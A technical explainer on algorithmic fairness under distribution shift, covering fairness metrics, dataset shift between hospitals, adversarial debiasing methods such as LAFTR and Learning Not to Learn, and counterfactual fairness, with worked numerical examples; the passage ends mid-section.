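# Fairness-enforcing training under distribution shift: what happens to adversarial and counterfactual debiasing at a new site

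## What does it mean for a classifier to be fair at one site and unfair at another?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs. Algorithmic fairness studies whether such programs treat groups of people equally, and a debiasing method is a training procedure meant to make them do so. Developers often check the result on data from the same source as the training data. But a hospital that adopts the program will use it on its own patients, who may be older or sicker, or scanned with a different machine. Researchers call such a change in the data a distribution shift. Most of the evidence on how it affects fairness comes from medical images and hospital records, and may not apply to lending or hiring.

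### How a classifier learns, and where groups come in

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) uses the usual notation, which has three variables. X is the input, such as an X-ray. Y is the label, equal to 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A is the sensitive attribute (race, sex, age band or skin type). The classifier f turns X into a score R between 0 and 1, and the prediction Ŷ is 1 whenever R exceeds a chosen threshold.

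Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the internal settings θ that minimise the average penalty over n training cases:

(1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This formula does not include the sensitive attribute. A group that makes up 5% of the training cases contributes 5% of the terms in the sum, so a model can do badly on that group and still have a low average.

Withholding A from the model does not solve the problem, because A can usually be inferred from other features (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). For example, deep networks can predict a patient's self-reported race, sex and age from medical images such as X-rays far better than radiologists can, according to work reviewed in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

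Debiasing methods therefore act on training itself. Many of them minimise a sum of the form error(θ) + λ × unfairness(θ), as Wei and Niethammer (2020) observe in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. To use the formula, someone has to choose a measure of unfairness.

### Measures of fairness

**Demographic parity** requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate:

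P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

One fairness criterion requires a clinic's classifier to flag the same share of women as of men. Hardt and colleagues object that a classifier can meet this criterion while picking out the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. They also point out that if a disease is more common in one group, a classifier that never makes a mistake violates the criterion.

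**Equalized odds** compares patients who have the same true condition:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if sick patients have the same chance of being detected in either group and healthy patients have the same chance of a false alarm. A perfect classifier always satisfies this criterion.

**Equal opportunity** keeps only the half of that condition with y = 1:

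P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

When a classifier is fair to two groups, sick patients in both have the same chance of detection, which means the same false-negative rate. For most diseases, Yang and colleagues compare false-negative rates, because a false negative is a missed illness. For the label "No Finding", a positive prediction means that the patient looks healthy, so a missed illness is a false positive, and they compare false-positive rates instead. The difference in the chosen rate between groups is the fairness gap. It can be large. Ordinary models trained to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points in false-negative rate between patients aged 18–40 and patients aged 80–100.

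**Calibration by group** concerns the score and not the yes-or-no prediction:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and group a

Of the patients to whom the program gives a 30% risk, 30% have the disease, among Black patients and among white patients alike.

A developer might hope to satisfy calibration and equal error rates together. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is possible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same disease rate. They state the error-rate condition in terms of scores: sick patients should have the same average score in both groups, and so should healthy patients. The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that is sick, s₁ the average score of its sick members and s₀ the average score of its healthy members. Calibration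 forces the group's average score to equal p, so

p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have that value. The exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. The conflict also shows up in trained models. Among Yang and colleagues' models for "No Finding", those with smaller gaps in error rate between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration error (a correlation of −0.85). Because disease rates differ between hospitals, the conflict may be absent at one hospital and unavoidable at another.

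**Worst-group performance** drops the demand for equality and looks at the group that the model serves worst:

min over a of M(f, a)

M(f, a) is any measure of how well the model f performs on group a. A common choice is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The lowest M(f, a) across groups measures how well the model diagnoses the group it serves worst.

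### The price of fairness

A classifier that flips a coin is fair by almost every measure, as Wei and Niethammer note, but it is too inaccurate to be useful. Fairness should therefore be judged by how much accuracy is lost to achieve it, and the standard way to show this is the Pareto front. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines the front as the set of models that can't be made fairer without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less fair.

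In a made-up example, model P has an AUROC of 0.85 and a gap of 12 points, model Q has 0.84 and 4 points, and model R has 0.82 and 6 points. Q has a higher AUROC and a smaller gap than R, so R is not on the Pareto front. P and Q are both on it, and choosing between them requires judging how much the gap matters.

Sweeping λ through a range of values in the training formula may not reveal the whole front, because a weighted sum skips models on the non-convex parts, as Wei and Niethammer show. A model on the front may still level down, closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Worst-group performance is a useful check, because harming the better-served group cannot raise it.

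The third caution, which bears most directly on a change of hospital, is that a front belongs to a particular population. Computing it exactly would require complete knowledge of that population's data, but a developer has only a sample. Fallah and colleagues study a linear model that must serve two groups and find that sampling error can raise one group's prediction error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss is slight. So a developer may miss the intended balance between groups even at the training hospital, and the front is different at another hospital.

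### How two hospitals can differ

Developers usually split their data into sets for training and tuning and a set held back for a final test. That final test is in-distribution because its patients, though new to the model, come from the same source as the training patients. An out-of-distribution test uses data from another source. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that results on held-back data often fail to represent performance in the clinic. In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests on outside data for clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment.

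*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences between two sites by which variable changes.

- **Demographic shift** is a change in P(A), the mix of patients. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, where the model came from, and a higher proportion of them were Black.
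- **Label shift**, or prevalence shift, is a change in how common the disease is among otherwise similar patients. The same breast-imaging comparison gives an idea of the range, although its figures do not adjust for who the patients were: 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Different habits of diagnosis can also shift the labels when the patients' health is the same.
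- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs themselves, so that the same patient with the same disease would produce a different image. New scanners and cameras are the usual cause. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, work with eye photographs that range from high-quality clinical images to phone pictures.

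(Usage varies. Many authors speak of covariate shift or label shift only when nothing else changes.)

Real hospitals seldom differ in one respect at a time. A compound shift changes several things at once, and Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that produces different pictures and also reaches different patients, some of them healthier than the old ones. They found a compound shift when they took a skin-condition classifier trained on cases from two US states and tested it on cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among them even after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed too. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. (Accuracy here means that the right condition was among the model's top three guesses.)

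A hospital may not notice such changes. One common check compares the spread of a model's scores at the new and old sites. When Roschewitz and colleagues altered the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays, this check detected fewer than 5% of the changes.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier that screens for a lung disease at hospital A misses 20% of the sick patients in each of two groups. The gap in false-negative rate is zero, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity. At hospital B, the same classifier with the same threshold misses 24% of the sick patients in group 1 and 35% of those in group 2.

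The model didn't change, but at hospital B its sensitivity fell by 4 points for group 1 and 15 points for group 2, which widened the gap between them from 0 to 11 points. If sensitivity had fallen by 15 points for both groups, the model would have been much worse at detecting illness but as fair as before. For every 1,000 sick patients in each group at hospital B, the model misses 240 in group 1 and 350 in group 2.

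Whether the program looks unfair at a new site can also depend on the fairness measure. Suppose a different hospital B has different disease rates from A, but its sick and healthy patients look the same as A's. The program still detects 80% of the sick in both groups and wrongly flags, say, 10% of the healthy, so equalized odds still holds. At hospital A, the disease affected 10% of each group, and the program flagged 17% of each. At this hospital B, it affects 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, and the program flags 17% and 31%. The flag rates now differ by 14 percentage points, which violates demographic parity, but the gap in false-negative rate is still zero.

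### Two collections of chest X-rays

Much of the research on real shifts relies on two public collections of chest radiographs. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from the inpatient and outpatient centres of Stanford Hospital in California, gathered between 2002 and 2017.

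Software, not doctors, labelled most of these images for research. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program that searches each radiologist's report for 14 observations and marks each as present, absent or uncertain. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, the same program labelled MIMIC-CXR. An "error" in a study of these collections therefore usually means that a classifier's prediction differs from the label the program extracted from a radiologist's report.

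The patients differ a good deal, as figures from Yang and colleagues show:

| | MIMIC-CXR (%) | CheXpert (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 47.8 | 40.7 |
| Black | 15.6 | 5.4 |
| Asian | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| No Finding | 39.8 | 10.0 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 20.0 | 38.6 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14.9 | 12.1 |

Moving a model between Boston and Stanford therefore involves a compound shift. Yang and colleagues followed one such model, trained in the ordinary way on CheXpert to predict "No Finding". At Stanford, its false-positive rates for women and men, meaning the shares of sick patients it labeled healthy, were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points, which is the same pattern as in the invented example but on a smaller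 scale.

Nobody had trained that model to be fair, so its equal error rates at Stanford may have been luck. Models trained to be fair can also lose their fairness at a new hospital, though one might expect it to hold up better. Does a model trained to be fair at hospital A stay fair, and as accurate, at hospital B?

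## How do adversarial training and Learning Not to Learn hide a sensitive attribute from a model?

A network can infer a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so adversarial debiasing tries to remove that information from the representation, the internal features that the network computes before it makes a prediction. If those features contain no information about sex, predictions based on them don't either. Learning Not to Learn (LNL) has the same aim and uses much of the same method, but it explicitly assumes that the training data differ from later data in a particular way.

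### An encoder, a label predictor and an adversary

The design has three networks. The encoder e turns an input X into a representation Z, which is a list of numbers. The label predictor g turns Z into the score R. Together, e and g form the classifier f. The adversary h uses Z to predict the sensitive attribute A, for example by outputting a 70% probability that the patient is a woman. Developers discard the adversary after training.

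Training repeats these steps on one small batch of patients after another:

1. The encoder computes Z for each patient.
2. The label predictor computes a score from Z, and the adversary computes a guess at A.
3. The training program compares both outputs with the truth, which gives a label loss and an adversary loss.
4. It adjusts the label predictor to lower the label loss and the adversary to lower the adversary loss.
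5. It adjusts the encoder to lower the label loss and *raise* the adversary loss.

Step 5 removes the attribute. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, carry it out with a gradient reversal layer. A gradient gives, for each internal setting of a network, how fast the loss changes as that setting changes, and ordinary training moves each setting a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The program computes gradients backwards, from the output towards the input. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −1. The same calculation that improves the adversary's guesses therefore changes the encoder so as to spoil them. Without the reversal, the encoder would make the groups easier to tell apart. (The layer in the earlier *Unsupervised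 Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) multiplies by −λ, which builds the weight on the penalty into the layer itself.)

The objective that most of these methods share, which Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) set out in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, looks like this for n training cases:

min over e and g, max over h: (1/n) Σ [ loss(g(zᵢ), yᵢ) − λ · loss(h(zᵢ), aᵢ) ], where zᵢ = e(xᵢ)

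This is the familiar sum of error and λ × unfairness, with the adversary's success as the measure of unfairness.

The weight λ controls how much label accuracy training gives up to hide A. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are only two possible encoders. The first reveals A. Its label loss is 0.40, and the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 90%, for an adversary loss of 0.105 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9). The second hides A. Its label loss is 0.45, and the adversary can give the correct group a probability of only 50%, for a loss of 0.693. Training picks the encoder with the lower total, which is the label loss minus λ times the adversary loss. At λ = 1 the totals are 0.295 for the first encoder and −0.243 for the second, so training picks the second. At λ = 0.05 they are 0.395 and 0.415, so it picks the first. The totals are equal at about λ = 0.085.

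Developers cannot tell from that number how large the fairness gap will be. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, point out that such a weight has no interpretable relationship to a limit on unfairness, so developers have to train many models and check the results. In their method, the developer sets the limit, and training raises the weight until the model meets it. One run of this method preserved more of the useful information in the data than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights.

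### From matching data sources to matching groups

Ganin and colleagues were not working on fairness. Their method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), is for a developer who has labelled data from one source and only unlabelled data from another. The adversary guesses which source an example came from. The reasoning rests on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which in outline is:

error on new source ≤ error on old source + distance between sources + β + sampling terms

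The distance depends on how well a classifier can tell the sources apart, so an encoder that makes them look alike shrinks it. The term β covers the errors that even the best single classifier would make on the two sources together. Ganin and colleagues drew two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each and rotated a second copy by 35 degrees. An ordinary network trained on the first copy misclassified some of the rotated points. DANN, which also trained on the rotated points but without their labels, classified them all correctly.

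Fairness researchers used the same method but replaced the data source with the sensitive attribute. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) credits Edwards and Storkey with this connection. In the original method, the adversary compares the old source with the new one, and training includes inputs from the new source. In the fairness version, the adversary compares, for example, women with men at the training hospital. The theorem's bound then relates the error for women to the error for men at that hospital and has no term for a second hospital.

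Hiding the attribute also limits accuracy at the first hospital when disease rates differ between groups. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, any classifier built on Z flags the same share of each, which is demographic parity, so it must misclassify some patients. Suppose that 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are sick, and the classifier flags a share s of both. Its error rate is at least |s − 10%| in group 1 and |s − 30%| in group 2, and these add up to at least 20 points. So at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more, however good the images are. Zhao and colleagues give the general result, proved by Zhao and Gordon, that the two error rates add up to at least the difference in disease rates.

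### Comparing the sick with the sick

One way to avoid this problem is to match the groups' representations separately for each label. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) did this for data sources. Its method, CDANN, drops earlier methods' assumption that the link between features and labels is the same in every source. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), CDANN has one adversary for each label value and one more for all the examples together, after a correction for how common each label is in each source. In a fairness version, the adversaries predict the patient's group. A group with more disease can then have more representations that lead to a positive prediction, so the classifier no longer has to flag both groups equally often.

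Li and colleagues claim this invariance only for new data that are not severely unbalanced between labels. Many medical labels may not meet that condition. For example, only 3.4% of the Boston X-rays are labeled as showing a collapsed lung.

CFair, the method of Zhao and colleagues, applies the same idea directly to fairness. It uses two adversaries, one for people with Y = 1 and one for people with Y = 0. If neither can detect any information about the group in Z, every predictor built on Z satisfies equalized odds, and the 20-point minimum in the example disappears. CFair also replaces the average error with the balanced error rate, the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. This is meant to bring the groups' overall error rates closer together as well. Under equalized odds, the difference in overall error equals the difference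 in disease rates multiplied by the difference between the false-positive and false-negative rates. With disease rates of 10% and 30%, a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the groups' overall error rates are 11% and 13%.

Zhao and colleagues tested CFair in-distribution on two non-medical datasets. In the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is sex. Every other method left a difference of about 12 points in overall error between men and women. CFair nearly eliminated this difference at the highest λ, but made more errors in total, partly because only a quarter of the people are high earners. In the COMPAS dataset, the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The two labels are almost equally common in this dataset, and CFair lost less accuracy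 than the other methods.

### An adversary that sees only the prediction

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives the adversary the classifier's score instead of its representation. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the score helps it predict the group only if the score contains information about the group that the label doesn't. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with the relevant label.

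They also alter the gradient that the classifier follows. A step that improves the classifier's predictions may happen to help the adversary too. So they remove the part of the label gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, and then add a push against the adversary:

∇L_label − proj(∇L_label onto ∇L_adversary) − α ∇L_adversary

Here α does the work of λ.

The paper gives an example of the resulting classifier on a toy dataset with two inputs. One is the group r, which is 0 or 1, and the other is a measurement u, which averages one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, learned the sum 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would not have removed the bias, because u also carries information about the group. The adversarial version learned 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which uses r to cancel the higher average of u in group 1. But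 the cancellation works only while that difference is one unit. At a site where u averaged two units higher in group 1, the same formula would favour group 1 again.

On the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues came close to equalized odds, while accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false-negative rate between women and men shrank from 8.3 points to 1.1, almost entirely because the model got worse for men, whose rate rose from 36.7% to 43.5%. The rate for women barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%.

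### What "transferable" meant in LAFTR

A penalty on one classifier's predictions doesn't constrain other classifiers later trained on the same features. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to buyers who train their own classifiers. Some buyers care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. Their method, LAFTR, therefore gives the adversary the whole representation and has a separate adversarial score for each fairness measure.

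For demographic parity, the adversary's score is:

(share of group 0 that it identifies correctly) + (share of group 1 that it identifies correctly) − 1

The score weights the two groups equally, whatever their sizes. The best possible adversary's score is an upper bound on the demographic-parity gap of any classifier built on Z. To see why, suppose that a classifier flags 40% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. An adversary could guess "group 1" for everyone the classifier flags and "group 0" for everyone else. It would be right about 40% of group 1 and 75% of group 0, for a score of 0.40 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.15, which is exactly the classifier's demographic-parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and the score adds up its success over the four combinations of group and label. Equal opportunity uses only the combinations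 for one label value.

Madras and colleagues tested transfer on the Heritage Health dataset, which holds insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. They trained an encoder with the equalized-odds adversary, using an index of the patient's other illnesses as the label, and added a network that reconstructs the original record from Z so that the encoder would keep information useful for other tasks. They then froze the encoder and split about 20,000 held-back patients into two groups. They used one group to train new classifiers, with no fairness penalty, to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten medical conditions, and tested them on the other group.

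LAFTR gave the fairest predictions in seven of the ten conditions. On average, its equalized-odds gap (the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates) was about 20% smaller than that of a model trained directly on the records without regard to fairness. In one case the gap fell from 0.419 to 0.199. An adversary that saw only predictions and labels, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, did no better in transfer than an ordinary fairness penalty.

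So the transfer experiment showed that the encoder carried over to new questions about patients it had not seen, but those patients came from the same source as its training data. The theorem does not cover a new population either, because an adversary's score at one hospital does not limit the gap at another. The encoder also takes the sensitive attribute, A, as an input, so a hospital that used it would have to record that attribute for each patient.

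### Learning Not to Learn

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, had a different aim. They wanted a network to stay accurate when an attribute that predicts the label in training stops predicting it. Such an attribute is a shortcut, and it might be the colour of an object or the race or gender of a person. They state the premise as a formula, which in the notation used here is:

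I(A; Y) in training ≫ I(A; Y) in testing ≈ 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. For two equally common groups, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the other variable completely reveals the group.

This is a strong assumption. It can hold for the colour of a handwritten digit, which has nothing to do with which digit it is, but it does not hold for a patient's age in most heart disease, because older patients are at higher risk at the new hospital too.

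LNL adds the mutual information between A and the representation to the ordinary training error, so that training minimises

error + λ · I(A; Z)

Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties, I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z). H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's group before anyone looks at Z, and training cannot change it. That leaves H(A | Z), the uncertainty that remains after looking at Z, which training should make as large as possible. Calculating it exactly would require the true probability of each group given Z, and nobody has that. Kim and colleagues estimate the probability with an auxiliary network, the bias predictor h, which learns to predict A from Z. The full objective is:

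min over e and g, max over h: E[ loss(g(Z), Y) + λ Σₐ hₐ(Z) log hₐ(Z) − μ · loss(h(Z), A) ]

E is the average over the training data, and hₐ(Z) is the probability that the bias predictor gives to group a. The term with μ is the usual adversarial penalty, which gradient reversal applies to the encoder. LNL adds the term with λ, which is lowest when the bias predictor gives every group the same probability. Training holds the bias predictor fixed while it adjusts the encoder to lower this term.

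The λ term favours an evenly split prediction over a confident mistake. This is useful because a high adversary loss does not by itself show that the information is gone. A bias predictor that labelled every woman a man and every man a woman would have a very high loss, but anyone could recover each person's sex by reversing its answers.

Kim and colleagues tested LNL by planting biases in public image collections. For the coloured digits, they gave each of the ten digits its own average colour in the training images, varied how tightly the colours clustered around it, and assigned colours at random in the test images. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues, 2020) lists LNL's accuracy as 81.8% when the colours clustered most tightly and 95.5% when they clustered least. Ordinary training scored 47.6% and 87.0%, but the comparison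 is rough because those figures come from a later run by Ragonesi and colleagues with a different network. LNL also did about as well as a network that Kim and colleagues trained and tested on grey digits, which is good evidence that LNL had stopped relying on colour.

The other experiments used photographs. Each dog-and-cat training set contained only bright dogs and dark cats, or only dark dogs and bright cats. Each celebrity-face training set contained only women under 30 and men 40 or older, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues tested each model on a mixed set and on the set with the opposite bias.

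| Task | Training images | Test images | Ordinary training (% correct) | LNL (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog or cat, hiding colour | Bright dogs, dark cats | Opposite bias | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Dog or cat, hiding colour | Bright dogs, dark cats | Mixed | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| Dog or cat, hiding colour | Dark dogs, bright cats | Opposite bias | 66.5 | 87.3 |
| Dog or cat, hiding colour | Dark dogs, bright cats | Mixed | 85.2 | 93.8 |
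| Gender, hiding age | Young women, older men | Opposite bias | 59.9 | 68.0 |
| Gender, hiding age | Young women, older men | Mixed | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Gender, hiding age | Older women, young men | Opposite bias | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| Gender, hiding age | Older women, young men | Mixed | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Age, hiding gender | Young women, older men | Opposite bias | 54.3 | 65.3 |
| Age, hiding gender | Young women, older men | Mixed | 77.2 | 77.4 |
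| Age, hiding gender | Older women, young men | Opposite bias | 48.9 | 62.2 |
| Age, hiding gender | Older women, young men | Mixed | 62.0 | 63.0 |

(The mixed set of dogs and cats had no public labels, so Kim and colleagues took the answers of a network trained on all 25,000 original training images as the truth.)

LNL beat ordinary training in every row of the table, with the largest gains where the bias was reversed. Gradient reversal alone produced a good part of the improvement, raising the first figure in the table from 75.0% to 83.6%. The gains on faces were smaller, at only 0.3 and 1.1 points before rounding for predicting age on the mixed set. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because age and gender, unlike colour and shape, are not fully independent, so removing information about one also removes useful information about the other. They conclude that a developer needs to understand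 a particular bias before removing it.

These are all measures of accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not report fairness gaps, so their results don't show whether LNL closes them. They also built their test sets to fit the premise or to go further and reverse the bias, and data from a real hospital may do neither.

### Information that the adversary misses

Kim and colleagues take the bias predictor's poor performance at the end of training as a sign that the encoder has removed the attribute. But the predictor could also perform poorly because it isn't good enough to find information that is still in Z. The obvious check is to freeze the encoder and train a fresh network, called a probe, to predict A from Z.

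Madras and colleagues ran this check on the Heritage Health data. Always guessing the more common age group would be right about 74% of the time. A probe was right 78.7% of the time on representations from an ordinary network and 76.1% on those from LAFTR. LAFTR therefore removed a little over half of the probe's small advantage over guessing, and some information about age remained.

In the same experiment, the probe could still identify age group even when maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, suggested that the two groups were almost indistinguishable. The discrepancy was about 400 times smaller for LAFTR than for the ordinary network, and nearly as small for one version of the adversary that saw only predictions and labels. The probe was right 78.7% of the time on that version, exactly as often as on the ordinary network.

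Song and colleagues show that an adversary's success gives a guaranteed upper limit on the mutual information between Z and A only if the adversary is the best possible one. If it falls short by ℓ, the limit must rise by ℓ, and a developer doesn't know ℓ.

Training the adversary harder can backfire, according to Ragonesi and colleagues, because if the adversary is perfect at every step, its gradients become so small that the encoder gets almost no signal about how to change. They instead use a network that estimates mutual information directly and does not compete with the encoder, so it can train for longer before each encoder step. Their method scored between 86.4% and 98.2% on the coloured digits, better than LNL at every level of bias, though the two were about equal on faces. It is less clear how much the adversary's training matters in practice. When Song and colleagues gave the adversary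 one, two, five or ten steps for each encoder step, the estimated leakage changed little on the Adult data and was higher with more steps on the health data.

### Results that change from run to run

Adversarial training is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues call it "hard to get right and often touchy", because poorly chosen settings make it diverge quickly. Their first models for the Adult data often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, the measure they were meant to satisfy. They corrected this by increasing α during training while shrinking the classifier's step size. Madras and colleagues attribute some of the unevenness in their own results to the same instability, and they plotted the median of seven runs at each setting. Ragonesi and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues gave no measure of how much LNL's results vary between runs.

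Developers normally choose λ by checking results on held-back data, but Ragonesi and colleagues point out that this data will probably have the same bias as the training data. So a value that looks best at hospital A may be a poor choice for hospital B.

In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (2026), Yata, Jena and colleagues trained a small network with a gradient reversal layer to predict diabetes while hiding the patient's age group (under 30, 30 to 50, or over 50). They used a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage and compared the network with logistic regression. Their fairness measure was the gap between the highest and lowest recall in the three groups, where recall is the share of patients with diabetes whom the model detects.

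On the main test set of 154 patients, debiasing made this gap more than twice as large:

| Age group | Patients with diabetes | Detected by logistic regression | Detected by the adversarial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Recall gap | | 0.0996 | 0.2153 |

The whole change comes from three patients. The oldest group had only 13 people, nine of them with diabetes, so each extra detection raised its recall by 11 points. The lowest recall in any age group rose slightly, from 55.6% before debiasing (the over-50s) to 56.3% afterwards (the under-30s).

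Yata and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, each splitting the patients differently into training and test sets. The average gap fell slightly with debiasing, from 0.3282 to 0.3033, but its standard deviation across runs was more than 0.27 for both models. Debiasing narrowed the gap in three runs, widened it in one and left it unchanged in one. The gap varied just as much for logistic regression, so most of the instability probably comes from the tiny groups rather than the adversary. Overall recall varied more for the adversarial model, with a standard deviation of 0.093 against 0.069, but five runs are too few to show a reliable difference.

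The adversary still identified the correct age group 62% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the largest group in the main test set. Yata and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses in the study. They chose λ on the same patients they used for the main test. They also did not train the same network without an adversary, so the effect of debiasing can't be separated from the effect of switching from logistic regression to a neural network.

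The five seeds produced different splits of one dataset of 768 women, so they did not test the model at another site. Even within this dataset, the sign of the result depended on which patients were used for training and which for testing. A hospital that tried such a model on its own patients would face this sampling noise as well as any real difference between the two populations.

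## How does counterfactual fairness work, and should it survive a change of population?

Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time, whereas adversarial debiasing compares groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. Under its definition, a prediction about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had she been a man. Nobody can observe the same patient as both a woman and a man, so a developer has to calculate the unobserved case from a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what affects what.

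### Computing a counterfactual

A structural causal model contains observable variables, such as a patient's group and test results, and background variables, written U. Background variables stand for unrecorded facts, such as how ill the patient is, and nothing else in the model causes them. An equation determines each observable variable's value from its causes. The model's graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect.

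In an invented example, a hospital scores the severity of each patient's illness, but its way of recording the score adds 10 points for everyone in group 1:

X = U + 10A

Here U is the true severity, and A is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0. A patient in group 1 has a recorded score of 60. Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl three steps for working out what her score would have been in group 0:

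1. Infer the background variables from what the hospital recorded. Her score is 60 and A is 1, so U = 60 − 10 = 50.
2. Change A to 0, and leave U as it is.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A. Her counterfactual score is 50 + 0 = 50.

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every patient with features x and group a, every prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

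The subscript A←a′ means that the predictor receives the features recomputed with A set to a′. Both sides start from the same patient's actual data, so the definition compares her with herself rather than with someone from the other group who has the same score.

A predictor that outputs X fails this test even though it does not use A, because it gives the patient 60 in one case and 50 in the other. The predictor X − 10A gives 50 both times and passes. So a fair predictor may need the patient's group as an input. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so pricing by car colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the regression removes the overcharge.

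### Training a counterfactually fair predictor

The simplest approach is to predict only from variables that A does not affect, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that any such predictor is counterfactually fair. But few recorded features may qualify, so they also allow predictions from inferred background variables.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting their first-year grades. The paper assumed that race and sex affected both entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, so no recorded feature could be used directly. One version of the method inferred a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and predicted from that. Another predicted exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex, then used only the part that race and sex did not explain. Fairness reduced accuracy somewhat. The root mean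 square error was 0.929 for the first version and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The training and test students came from the same survey, so the experiment did not test whether the method transfers to a new population.

Developers can instead let the model use all the features and penalise it when its prediction for a case differs from its prediction for the counterfactual x′:

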